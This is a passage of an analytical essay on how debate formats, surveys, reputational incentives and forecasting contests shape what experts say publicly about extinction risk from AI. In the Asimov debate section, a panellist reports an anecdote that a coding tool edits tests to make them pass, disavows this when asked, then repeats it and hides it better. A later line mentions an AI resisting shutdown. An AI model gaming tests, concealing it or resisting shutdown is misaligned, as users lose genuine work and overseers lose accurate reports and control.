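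Even a perfect count would have measured only persuasion. A team that reduces the share of the audience who disagree with it from 90 to 60 percent has argued effectively, but its conclusion may still be false. How far people move also depends on what they have already heard. One reader of von Wendt's post shared most of LeCun's views but moved towards Bengio, because LeCun and Mitchell had made only points he already knew.

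Commentators mostly thought their own side had won. Von Wendt thought Bengio and Tegmark had by far the better case. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who reviewed the debate on the machine-learning podcast MLST, found the panellists' arguments largely speculative and said that Tegmark had offered no credible mechanism for extinction.

### Five experts, yes or no

In October 2025 The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, published *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues. The editors had put that question to five experts at Australian institutions, without explaining why they chose these five. Each expert answered yes or no and then wrote a few paragraphs, and three of the five said no.

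| Expert | Label | Main reason | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Snoswell | No | Current AI only matches patterns, and the real danger is poor human choices | Future kinds of technology could change this assessment |
| Niusha Shafiabady | Yes | Growing capabilities make large-scale misuse likelier and can erode human control | A catastrophe is not inevitable |
| Sarah Vivienne Bentley | No | People write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat is human | AI is changing life so much that "perhaps" it is an existential threat |
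| Seyedali Mirjalili | Yes | Militarisation and surveillance could destroy civilisation | People using AI worry him more than AI taking over |
| Simon Coghlan | No | There is little evidence that a devastating superintelligence is coming soon | Nobody can rule out a breakthrough |

The experts' yes-or-no answers match their reasons only loosely. Snoswell, Bentley and Mirjalili all see the danger in what people decide to do with AI, yet two of them answered no and one answered yes. They differ mainly on whether a catastrophe people cause with AI counts as a risk posed by AI. Snoswell and Shafiabady both regard today's systems as limited, but they gave opposite answers because he judged the technology as it is now and she judged where it is heading.

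None of the five gave their own probability. Shafiabady cited surveys in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction-level outcomes this century at about 5 percent, which she called small but "not negligible". Someone else could accept that estimate and still answer no, meaning that such an outcome probably won't happen. The verb "pose" can be read either way, as it could in Toronto.

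A slightly different question would have changed the tally. All five could have answered yes, for the same reasons they gave, if the editors had asked whether AI might ever contribute to an existential catastrophe. Most of those reasons would have supported answering no to a question about whether AI was likely to wipe out humanity on its own within a few years.

Other publishers then simplified the tally further. Startup Daily's *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025) had "60% said no" in its headline, though if one expert's label had changed from no to yes, the result would have been 60 percent yes. A New Zealand website republished the article by Snoswell and colleagues and wrote in the page's web address that two out of five experts say AI will kill us all. Those two experts, Shafiabady and Mirjalili, did not write that, and both described measures they thought would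 reduce the danger.

### The Asimov debate

The American Museum of Natural History in New York devoted its annual Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate to AI in March 2026. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson moderated. The museum invited six panellists instead of its usual five because the topic was so broad, and none of them had to defend a motion. The transcript in the museum's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026) seems to misattribute a few passages. For example, it attributes a long warning to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who then argues against it. The speaker was almost certainly Soares.

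Soares predicted that if companies use anything like current methods to build AI that surpasses the best humans at every mental task, it will pursue goals nobody intended and people will "die as a side effect". He did not say when companies might build it or how likely they were to succeed.

Tyson then asked Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, a single question: whether superintelligence was real, whether people could achieve it and whether it would kill us all. "I don't know if it'll kill us," she replied, adding that we might kill ourselves. When he pressed her, she said she found it hard to see AI becoming so dangerous "at least in the short term", because it was ultimately mathematics. Her answer was direct but covered only the near future. Later in the evening, a speaker (Chris Callison-Burch in the transcript, but probably Soares again) replied that a house cat is just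 biochemistry and can't kill you, which "doesn't mean that tigers are fake". The comparison shows that Rush's reason doesn't establish that AI is safe, but it isn't evidence that anyone is about to build a dangerous system.

Schmidt's answer, like LeCun's, included predictions about what people would do as well as what machines would do. He said that the alarm "presumes some discoveries that have not occurred yet" and that people could contain a superintelligence if one ever appeared. He would want humanity to decide what to allow once AI systems begin to improve themselves, and he expected serious regulation at that point.

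The exchange that came closest to offering evidence was about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A speaker, probably Soares, said that when the tool is asked for a program that passes certain tests, it sometimes edits the tests to make them easier. If asked whether the user wanted that, he said, it answers no, but it may then do the same thing again and hide it better. This is relevant to Mitchell's 2023 argument because it describes a system that can apparently tell what the user wants and still does something else. It is an anecdote about a present-day tool, and he did not say how often this happens. Schmidt replied that the system will do all the steps if the user tells it to. "Sometimes," said Soares. Tyson soon asked another panellist about biased training data, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

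Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, considered job loss far more serious than the prospect that "a terminator is going to emerge and kill us all", which he described as speculative fiction. His dismissal of that scenario doesn't show how likely he thought other routes to catastrophe were.

Latanya Sweeney of Harvard mentioned "existential harms in the future" only to say that many harms were happening already. Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California, whom the American Museum of Natural History also lists as a Microsoft researcher, spoke about energy, labour, war and concentrated power. Tyson never asked either of them whether AI could end humanity, so it would be unfair to call them evasive.

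Soares asked whether everyone could join hands on not dying to a rogue superintelligence, and Tyson said the panel had "good agreement on that one". The panelists agreed that they didn't want this to happen, but Soares and Schmidt had just disagreed about whether they were in danger of it.

In the final round Tyson asked all six to describe the world's relationship with AI in 2030. Rush expected more useful assistants and perhaps self-driving cars in New York. Schmidt bet that democracy would survive and that everyone would have an AI assistant. Sweeney described the future she wanted, Crawford set out two possible paths, and Callison-Burch said that success would depend on giving AI the right values. Tyson asked Soares, the most alarmed of the six, more bluntly, "Are we all dead?" Soares avoided the question. He talked about how worried Silicon Valley was and said he hoped that by 2030 governments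 would be negotiating a treaty against superintelligence.

Tyson, the moderator, spoke last, siding with Soares. He compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons and called for a treaty under which "no one should build it". He had disclosed at the start that he was suing Anthropic, as part of a class action, for pirating his books. The museum held no vote, so there is no measure of what the audience concluded.

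### The Harvard survey

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented his book at a public lecture at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised objections. The audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares themselves wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports what the audience thought before and after.

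Respondents estimated how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a comparably severe and permanent disempowerment, choosing one of seven ranges from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention, so their answers are conditional estimates, like the one Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic. They also said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

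About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range, which the paper reports by its midpoints as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. But 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one afterwards and 6 a lower one. The mean rose less than the median, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. A median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle of the ranking move up one range.

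Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already high, and it rose from 93 to 96 percent, a net gain of two people. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

The starting point was high because the audience was self-selected. People chose to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and those who found the idea silly had little reason to attend. When students surveyed Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed with the same sentence about global priority. The two-year gap and differences in age may explain some of the difference, but the 93 percent does not represent the university, let alone the public. The matched sample also leaves out roughly half of those present, who may have reacted differently.

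Self-selection doesn't explain why answers changed during the evening, because the same 89 people answered both times. Random wavering doesn't explain it either. If each of the 35 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, at least 29 would have gone up in only about one in 17,000 such evenings.

Kestin and Soares would have needed a control group to find out what caused the change. They could, for instance, have randomly assigned half of the people who wanted to attend to a lecture of the same length by a sceptic, and given both groups the same two surveys. If the sceptic's audience had moved just as far in the other direction, that would suggest the Harvard result had more to do with hearing one speaker for an hour than with the strength of his case. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may also have played a role. The poll was anonymous, but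 respondents had just listened to an author argue for a high number and could guess what he hoped to see. Nobody surveyed them again weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

The change was largest among people who said they had known little about the subject. Of those 15, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, but two is a very small number. The experts may also have heard the arguments before. Respondents rated their earlier knowledge after the event, and some may have rated it lower because the talk had impressed them.

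### How the format shaped the answers

An expert might put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 8 percent, mostly because of how people might use it. In Toronto, she could have argued for either side, depending on what she took "threat" to mean. In The Conversation, she might have answered yes like Mirjalili or no like Bentley. In the Harvard survey, she would have given a number or at least a range, and the range from 5 to 20 percent was labeled "unlikely". On the museum stage, she might have talked about war or surveillance and never reached the question.

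Opponents were better than moderators at getting direct answers. At the Munk Debate, Tegmark asked the other side in his rebuttal how likely superhuman AI was and how they would control it. At the museum, Soares and Schmidt began a similar cross-examination, but Tyson had four other guests to include. No panellist there came as close to giving a probability of catastrophe as Tegmark did with his figure of more than 10 percent, or LeCun with his asteroid comparison.

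LeCun admitted in a one-to-one interview that nobody knew whether his safer design would work, but he had no reason to dwell on that in front of an audience about to vote. Experts can include such qualifications in longer written replies, as Coghlan and Snoswell did, but readers who see only "60% said no" miss them.

These comparisons at most suggest some of the ways an event's format can affect experts' answers, because the events also differed in year, speakers and audience. Four events chosen because they were well documented cannot show how often experts avoid the question or how often organisers fail to ask it. To estimate that, researchers would have to pick events at random from a long list, including events nobody wrote about, and have people classify the replies without knowing who gave them.

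## Why experts may say less than they believe

Even a careful count of experts' public answers would not show whether they privately believed something stronger. An expert who calls the risk "speculative" on stage may believe that, or may privately put it at 15 percent. Experts can also understate their skepticism, as when a researcher who thinks the danger is negligible tells anxious colleagues that it deserves serious study.

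At least four mechanisms can lead an expert to hold back.

| Mechanism | Why the expert holds back | What should bring a franker answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being classed with cranks | Listeners may take anyone who says this for a crank or a zealot | Anonymity, or hearing respected people say it |
| Loyalty to or dependence on an employer | A frank answer could harm the company, or the expert's career there | Anonymity, or leaving the company |
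| Scientific caution | Scientists learn to demand strong evidence before they make a dramatic claim | Better evidence, or a request for a best guess |
| Pluralistic ignorance | The expert wrongly thinks that few colleagues agree | Learning what colleagues think |

Pluralistic ignorance is a mistaken belief about what other people think, and it silences only those who mind being in a minority. It also tends to result from the other three reasons for saying less, because people judge their colleagues' opinions mostly by what they hear them say.

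### What a warning suggests about the speaker

The economist Glenn Loury argued in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994) that listeners judge speakers as well as arguments, asking, "What type of person would say such a thing?" Loury considers the question reasonable, because a speaker whose aims differ from the listeners' may be trying to manipulate them. Speakers can anticipate this question, so some keep quiet.

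In the 1980s, for example, American students demanded that universities sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. A university president might have believed that economic pressure would hurt black South Africans more than it helped them. But the South African government was the most visible proponent of that argument, so a president who repeated it would have sounded as if they opposed the struggle against apartheid.

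Suspicion of people who speak out can sustain itself. People who share a community's values usually care most about their standing in it, so they are the first to fall silent. Those who keep speaking are then more likely not to share those values, and listeners are right to be wary of them. Loury compares this to people hoarding good coins and spending bad ones. Moderates keep their opinions to themselves, and public debate becomes more polarised than people's actual opinions.

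Bart Selman recalled that in 2009 most warnings about superintelligence came from outside AI research and seemed too alarmist, which gave AI researchers a similar reason to stay silent. Suppose that 20 of every 100 speakers are alarmists, who warn of catastrophe whatever the evidence, and the other 80 are sincere and warn only if they have seen evidence of danger. A quarter of each group has seen such evidence. If all the sincere speakers with evidence speak up, 20 of them warn alongside the 20 alarmists, so a listener who knows nothing else about a person giving a warning should think there is a 50 percent chance that the person is an alarmist.

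| Situation | Sincere speakers who warn | Alarmists who warn | Chance that a warner is an alarmist | Chance that a warner has evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter have evidence, and all of them speak | 20 | 20 | 50% | 63% |
| A quarter have evidence, but half of the sincere ones stay silent | 10 | 20 | 67% | 50% |
| A quarter have evidence, but all of the sincere ones stay silent | 0 | 20 | 100% | 25% |
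| Three quarters have evidence, and all of them speak | 60 | 20 | 25% | 94% |

Each time a sincere speaker goes silent, giving a warning becomes more embarrassing for the rest. Once all the sincere speakers have stopped, a warning carries no information, because the people who still give warnings are no more likely than anyone else to have evidence. The process can also reverse. When evidence becomes common and people talk about it, someone who gives a warning is probably sincere, even though there are as many alarmists as before.

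### Staying silent to keep one's influence

An expert may hold back without being vain or timid. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris turned Loury's idea into a mathematical model. A decision-maker must choose how strongly to respond to a danger that has a 50% chance of being real, and his adviser has evidence that is usually right. She may be sincere and want a good decision, as he does, or she may be biased and want the strongest possible response in every case. After he decides, everyone learns whether the danger was real, and the two then face a new, unrelated danger.

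Suppose that an adviser's evidence is right nine times in ten, that the person she advises starts out 80 percent confident in her sincerity, and that a biased adviser would always warn. If she tells him that the first danger isn't real, he becomes certain that she is sincere. If she warns him and the danger is real, his confidence still falls to 78 percent, because a biased adviser would have given the same warning. If she warns him and the danger isn't real, it falls to 29 percent.

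Her reputation then determines how much he listens the second time. If she reassured him about the first danger, a warning about the second raises his estimate of it from 50 to 90 percent. If she correctly warned him about the first, his estimate rises only to 76 percent, and if she gave a false alarm, only to 57. A sincere adviser who expects the second decision to matter much more therefore has a reason to reassure him about the first danger, even if her evidence indicates that it is real. But he can work this out, so he will discount her reassurance. Morris proves that if the adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

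Suspicion of advisers also has benefits. Biased advisers exaggerate less when they have a reputation to protect, and decision-makers gradually learn whom to trust. Morris finds that whether these benefits outweigh the lost warnings depends on the values assumed.

Morris's model applies better to experts who give a probability without explaining it than to experts who publish research, because its adviser can only say yes or no and the decision-maker cannot examine her evidence. If a researcher publishes an experiment in which an AI system resists being shut down, sceptics can check it whatever they think of her, but if she only says that her P(doom) is 15 percent, she depends almost entirely on her reputation. She also cannot expect events to settle the matter soon, whereas in the model they do.

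Alarmists exaggerate on purpose, whereas cranks believe what they say but judge evidence badly. An earlier draft, Morris (1997), also covers cranks. Suppose half of all scientists are careful and report a certain startling result only when it is real, which happens once in 100 experiments. The careless half report it in those cases and, by mistake, in nine others. Ten of every 11 scientists who report the result are then careless, so a careful scientist who sees it might sensibly publish some duller findings first. In this version of the argument, only very surprising findings endanger a reputation, so an expert could speak freely about biased algorithms but hesitate to talk about extinction. The wish to impress can also have the opposite effect. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen have shown that contests between forecasters can reward exaggeration.

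### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists may understate a danger even when describing it in full wouldn't hurt their reputations. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one because science prizes restraint and dispassion.

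They drew mainly on forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. But temperatures stayed within the range projected in 2001, and the IPCC's first report had predicted more warming than occurred.

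Forecasters can say exactly what they believe and still forecast too low, so these comparisons are not evidence that they understated their beliefs. Brysse and colleagues came closer to finding such evidence in their interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". He attributed this to a fear of crying wolf. This is his account of his colleagues' views, and nobody recorded their private guesses at the time.

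The fear had some basis. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of causing panic, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some over the Antarctic did open in the winter of 2010 to 2011.

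Fear of ridicule, rather than scientific caution, could explain the ozone story. To separate the two, Brysse and colleagues examined a dispute with no industry or political party behind it. When some scientists proposed that a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, many geologists and palaeontologists resisted. One palaeontologist wrote that his colleagues would favour a hypothesis that fitted the data and satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". But the geologists' doubts were sincere. If caution lowers a scientist's own estimate, as it apparently did here, the low number she gives in public is what she believes, and she would give the same number in an anonymous survey.

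Caution can also mislead when scientists decline to estimate something. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The projection left out any future acceleration in the flow of the polar ice sheets because the scientists who wrote it did not trust the available models, and several of them told interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but readers could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. Similarly, when an expert declines on principle to estimate the risk from AI, listeners may conclude that there is none. The expert can prevent this by adding that the risk might be large.

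Climate scientists' professional norms may make them too cautious in their predictions, but it is uncertain how far this applies to AI researchers. Researchers in both fields learn the same norms, and members of the 2009 AAAI panel wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely before anyone had worked out how unlikely. But the panel reported that it was sceptical of such outcomes, so its members may have said what they thought. Climate scientists could check old projections against tide gauges, but no such record exists for extinction. Brysse and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger in groups, such as the IPCC authors who had to agree on a text, whereas AI experts mostly speak for themselves. Many AI experts also work for companies that gain from dramatic promises about the technology. Forecasts of AI capabilities are a better test of excessive caution, because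 they can be checked within a few years.

### Employees who speak

Experts who depend on an employer may hold back because, by answering frankly, they could lose a promotion or upset a company in which they own shares. Loyalty can keep them quiet just as effectively. Tom Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon, when he resigned from Anthropic in September, said the company was racing to build superintelligence because it believed itself the only responsible AI lab. An employee who shares that belief may be very worried about AI and still avoid criticising Anthropic in public, since criticism could help a less careful rival.

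Coxon also accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of downplaying the potential power of what they were building, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. He added that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. If both statements are true, the companies tell the public something milder than many of their staff believe. The newspaper does not report that he accused any particular executive of hiding a private estimate.

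Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, backed him up. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. The summary at the top of the article changed the period to "this decade", which leaves three or four years.

Hubinger's number is direct evidence of what one expert is willing to say in public, while his "we" and Coxon's "people building AI" are testimony about colleagues. Both men were well placed to know, but they may have talked mostly to people who shared their concerns. Hubinger and an engineer who puts the risk at 1 percent could also both truthfully say that AI could kill everyone, because "could" fits a wide range of probabilities.

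The two cases give conflicting evidence about whether employees have to hold back in public. Coxon made his accusation as he left, as one would expect if they do. But people who resign over a danger are likely to be unusually worried, so he may always have been more alarmed than those who stayed. Hubinger stayed and published his estimate under his own name, so at least one Anthropic employee could say such a thing in public, though a safety researcher may have more freedom to do so than a salesperson. To measure how much employment affects what people say, researchers would need the views of many employees before and after they left, including those who left for ordinary reasons such as a better salary.

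### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Researchers can measure pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own opinion and for a guess about everyone else's. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in this way. The survey ran in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so the answers are now dated.

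Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement, or decline to take a side. The published percentages leave out those who declined. Respondents then guessed what share of respondents would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20 to 80–100 percent. Michael and colleagues analysed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers with the field's main association in the previous three years. They were about 5 percent of those eligible. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 37 percent had heard about the survey through Twitter.

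Of the respondents who took a side on the statement about catastrophe, 36 percent agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". They could agree without thinking such a disaster likely or expecting it to be permanent, so the figure is weak evidence of their views on existential catastrophe. Some respondents, however, commented that they would have agreed if the statement had used a milder comparison than nuclear war.

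On several other subjects respondents misjudged one another badly.

| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |
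| It is unethical to release a system that is easy to misuse | 57% | 59% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring fields | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |

The average guess stays between 47 and 65 percent in every row, while actual agreement ranges from 17 to 88 percent. People who don't know what their colleagues think may well guess near the middle, which would be roughly right for opinions that divide the field evenly, too low for popular opinions and too high for rare ones. Some of the mismatches may therefore reflect ignorance rather than a particular false belief. Those who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average.

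Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed with the catastrophe statement. If NLP researchers had been hiding their fears from one another, their average guess should have been well below that. Michael and colleagues point out many gaps between guesses and actual opinion, but they mention none when discussing this statement. They suggest instead that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion, since almost nine in ten respondents thought the field's effect on the world had been good and would continue to be, and the average guesses were more than 15 points too low. This concerns the field as a whole, and someone can be optimistic about it while fearing a catastrophe. For example, 23 percent of respondents expected NLP to do good overall and also agreed that a catastrophe was plausible.

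### Warning together

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety wrote its one-sentence statement on extinction partly to make such concerns easier to voice. A joint statement makes speaking less risky because nobody has to go first. In the example with 100 speakers, if the silent half of those with evidence signed at once, the chance that any one warner was an alarmist would fall from 67 to 50 percent. A joint statement also corrects mistaken beliefs about colleagues. A worried researcher can learn from an anonymous survey that a third of her field agrees with her, but from a list of signatures she can learn who agrees, and the signers know she can see their names.

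By July 2026, employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the American government to coordinate a global slowdown in AI development. The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some had co-founded these companies, according to the L.A. Times. They were asking for a policy that could delay their own employers' products, whereas signatories in 2023 had only to agree on a priority. A junior employee presumably risks less by signing when a founder has signed too, though she may also feel pressured to sign.

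The two documents show that open concern became more common, but not that people had been hiding it. In the example, the number of people who sincerely warn doubles if those who were silent find the courage to speak, and triples if the share with evidence rises from a quarter to three quarters. Either change could produce a longer list of names. AI systems improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, so many signatories may have been reporting a new belief. A signature on the 2026 letter is also weaker evidence of what someone believes about extinction than Hubinger's number is, since the signer might want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or unemployment.

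### When silence is not a sign of fear

Loury's and Morris's reasoning also applies to experts who think the risk is low. Loury's examples include suspected communists in America during the Cold War and Muslims critical of Islam. In an organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe, it may be embarrassing to say that there is little to prevent. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people there would play down the risk whatever the evidence, perhaps to please the industry, and that the other 80 do so only if they have found good reasons. The percentages for suspected alarmists then apply to suspected apologists. A safety researcher who comes to think the risk is one in 1,000 may tell her colleagues only that it is "very uncertain", especially since her job depends on the problem being serious. If many researchers do this, the public estimates from such organisations will be higher than what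 their staff believe. Coxon's and Hubinger's testimony does not help to show how common this is.

Silence also doesn't show that experts are secretly afraid. In the example, a quarter of the sincere speakers have evidence of danger. If half of these stay silent, the silent group consists of 10 people with evidence and 60 without, so a silent speaker has a 14 percent chance of having evidence. Even if all 20 stay silent, the chance is only 25 percent, the same as for any sincere speaker. Silence could suggest hidden fear if unworried experts usually said they were unworried, because fewer of the silent experts would then be unworried. But anyone making that argument has to show that unworried experts do speak up.

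Loury, in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, warns that apparent consensus can stop being evidence when people risk penalties for speaking candidly. That is a reason to give less weight to a profession's calm public statements, but not to assume that its members are privately alarmed. If warnings and silence both count as proof of fear, no behaviour could contradict the claim that experts are afraid.

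The theory that experts say less than they believe can be tested if it predicts something besides their silence. If experts hold back because they fear ridicule or their employers, the same people should give higher estimates of the risk anonymously than under their own names, and employees who leave for unrelated reasons should become more outspoken. If the cause is pluralistic ignorance, experts should underestimate how many colleagues share their concern, and should speak more freely once they learn the true figure. Anonymous surveys of AI researchers provide only half of the first comparison, because nobody can match an anonymous answer to the same person's public statements.

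## Why experts may say more than they believe

Experts can also overstate their beliefs, making public statements that are stronger or more certain than what they believe. Overstatement can be alarming or reassuring. A researcher who privately puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 60 percent overstates the danger if she calls it certain, and a colleague who puts it at 3 percent overstates the safety if he says there is no risk.

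Statements near both extremes are easy to find. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* attributes "near-certainty" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Both men may believe what they said, and their statements don't contradict each other, since companies might not build such a machine by 2030.

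Taken literally, 0 and 100 percent are estimates that no evidence could change. Someone who starts at 1 percent and then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't should move to about 50 percent, but someone who starts at 0 should stay there. Few people mean that, so "0 percent" usually stands for something small. The rounding matters because, as the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He complains that well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. By his rule, a 2 percent chance of extinction calls for precautions that would seem unnecessary if the estimate were rounded down to zero.

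### Competing for attention, or for a reputation

Some forecasters, like the biased adviser in Stephen Morris's model, exaggerate to influence a decision. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that forecasters may misreport their beliefs even if they don't care what anyone decides.

In one model of forecasting, every forecaster knows the common view and also has some private evidence. Suppose the forecasters are predicting how many new medicines a regulator will approve next year, and the common view is 10. One forecaster's own evidence, taken alone, points to 30. The common view and her evidence deserve equal weight, so her honest forecast is 20.

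First suppose she enters a contest with many rivals, in which the closest forecast wins and people who tie share the prize. Most of her rivals' forecasts lie fairly near 10, so she would share the prize with far fewer people if she were right about 25 than if she were right about a number near 10. Going slightly above 20 gives her less competition and hardly reduces her chance of being right. If all her rivals were honest, her best forecast would be 30, which ignores the common view. But her rivals reason the same way and spread out too, which reduces the advantage. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, each forecaster gives her own evidence a weight of about 62 percent instead of 50, and this one forecasts 22.4.

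Now suppose she wants a reputation for being well informed. Once the regulator has published the true number, her audience will judge how good her evidence was. A naive audience assumes she reported honestly, so it infers from a forecast of 20 that her evidence pointed to 30. She expects the true number to be about 20, so evidence of 30 will probably look too high. She would rather appear to have had evidence pointing to 20, which would have led to an honest forecast of 15. She therefore says 15, which is closer to the common view than the 20 she expects.

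Wary listeners know this trick and correct for it. But if they could work out her exact evidence from her forecast, she would again have a reason to misrepresent that evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that she cannot convey all her information in any equilibrium. In the simplest equilibrium where her forecast is informative, she says only "high" or "low", meaning that her evidence points above or below 10. Listeners who hear "high" can form an unbiased estimate, but they can't tell whether her evidence pointed to 11 or 30.

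The table also includes a forecaster whose private evidence points to 2. In the formulas, *r* is the precision of the private evidence divided by the precision of the common view. Here, *r* equals 1.

| Motive | Weight on own evidence | Forecast if own evidence says 30 | Forecast if own evidence says 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | *r*/(1 + *r*) = 0.50 | 20 | 6 |
| Reputation, naive audience | the honest weight squared = 0.25 | 15 | 8 |
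| Reputation, wary audience | no exact weight | "high" | "low" |
| Winning a contest | (√(*r*² + 4*r*) − *r*)/2 ≈ 0.62 | 22.4 | 5.1 |

A contest therefore pushes both forecasters away from the common view. If AI experts compete for attention in a similar way, those more worried than average will sound too alarming and those less worried will sound too reassuring. For a P(doom), the model can indicate only the direction of the exaggeration, not its size, because it uses a bell curve, which extends below 0 percent and above 100.

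Ottaviani and Sørensen report that studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts found exaggeration rather than drift towards the common view. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce studied a panel of economists who made these forecasts for the Wall Street Journal. They found signs that independent economists made more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions, which would make sense if independent economists depend more on being noticed.

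### When nobody can check the forecast

Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model applies to outcomes that forecasts cannot affect and that people later observe. Extinction meets neither condition. People who warn of a catastrophe usually hope to prevent it, so a successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

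In the model, forecasters drift towards the common view because the audience will eventually compare their evidence with the truth. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss earlier work by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which the audience never learns the truth. People with better evidence have honest opinions further from the common view, so someone who wants to look skilled can exaggerate. An expert who puts the risk at 10 percent because many others do reveals no special knowledge, but one who says 95 percent or one in a million seems to know something others don't.

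A forecast of extinction by a certain date is easier to prove wrong than a forecast of safety. If people are alive in 2031, anyone who predicted almost certain extinction by 2030 will be visibly wrong. Anyone who put the risk at 0 percent will seem to have been right, although a person who put it at 5 percent also expected to survive. If the reassuring forecast is wrong, nobody will be left to point that out. Experts who predict doom without giving a date also avoid being proved wrong.

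### Which experts people hear

The public could hear mostly extreme views even if every expert were honest. Suppose that among 1,000 experts, 50 think a catastrophe is almost certain, 50 think it is practically impossible, and 900 hold views in between. A producer who wants a lively discussion might invite one guest from each extreme, and viewers would get a poor idea of what the 1,000 believe.

Philip Tetlock found signs of such selection in political forecasting. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. The experts who appeared most in the media tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock argues that the media look for people who can tell a simple, confident story built around one big idea, and that such people tend to forecast less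 accurately than those who combine many ideas and admit doubts. His finding is a correlation, so fame may also have made some experts bolder. It also doesn't show which side is wrong about AI, because people on either side can tell a simple, confident story.

Listeners can reward confidence too. In a 2004 experiment, the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people two imaginary financial advisers' estimates of the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser gave moderate probabilities, and the other gave probabilities more extreme than the results justified. Participants tended to prefer the extreme adviser and to think he knew more. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which listeners treat confidence as a sign of competence.

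Trusting confident people works well enough when they usually have good evidence and listeners can stop trusting them after seeing a mistake. In experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published in 2007, people at first found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. But when both turned out to be wrong about a detail, the confident witness lost more credibility. An expert who is very sure about extinction doesn't face this penalty unless listeners check her shorter-term claims.

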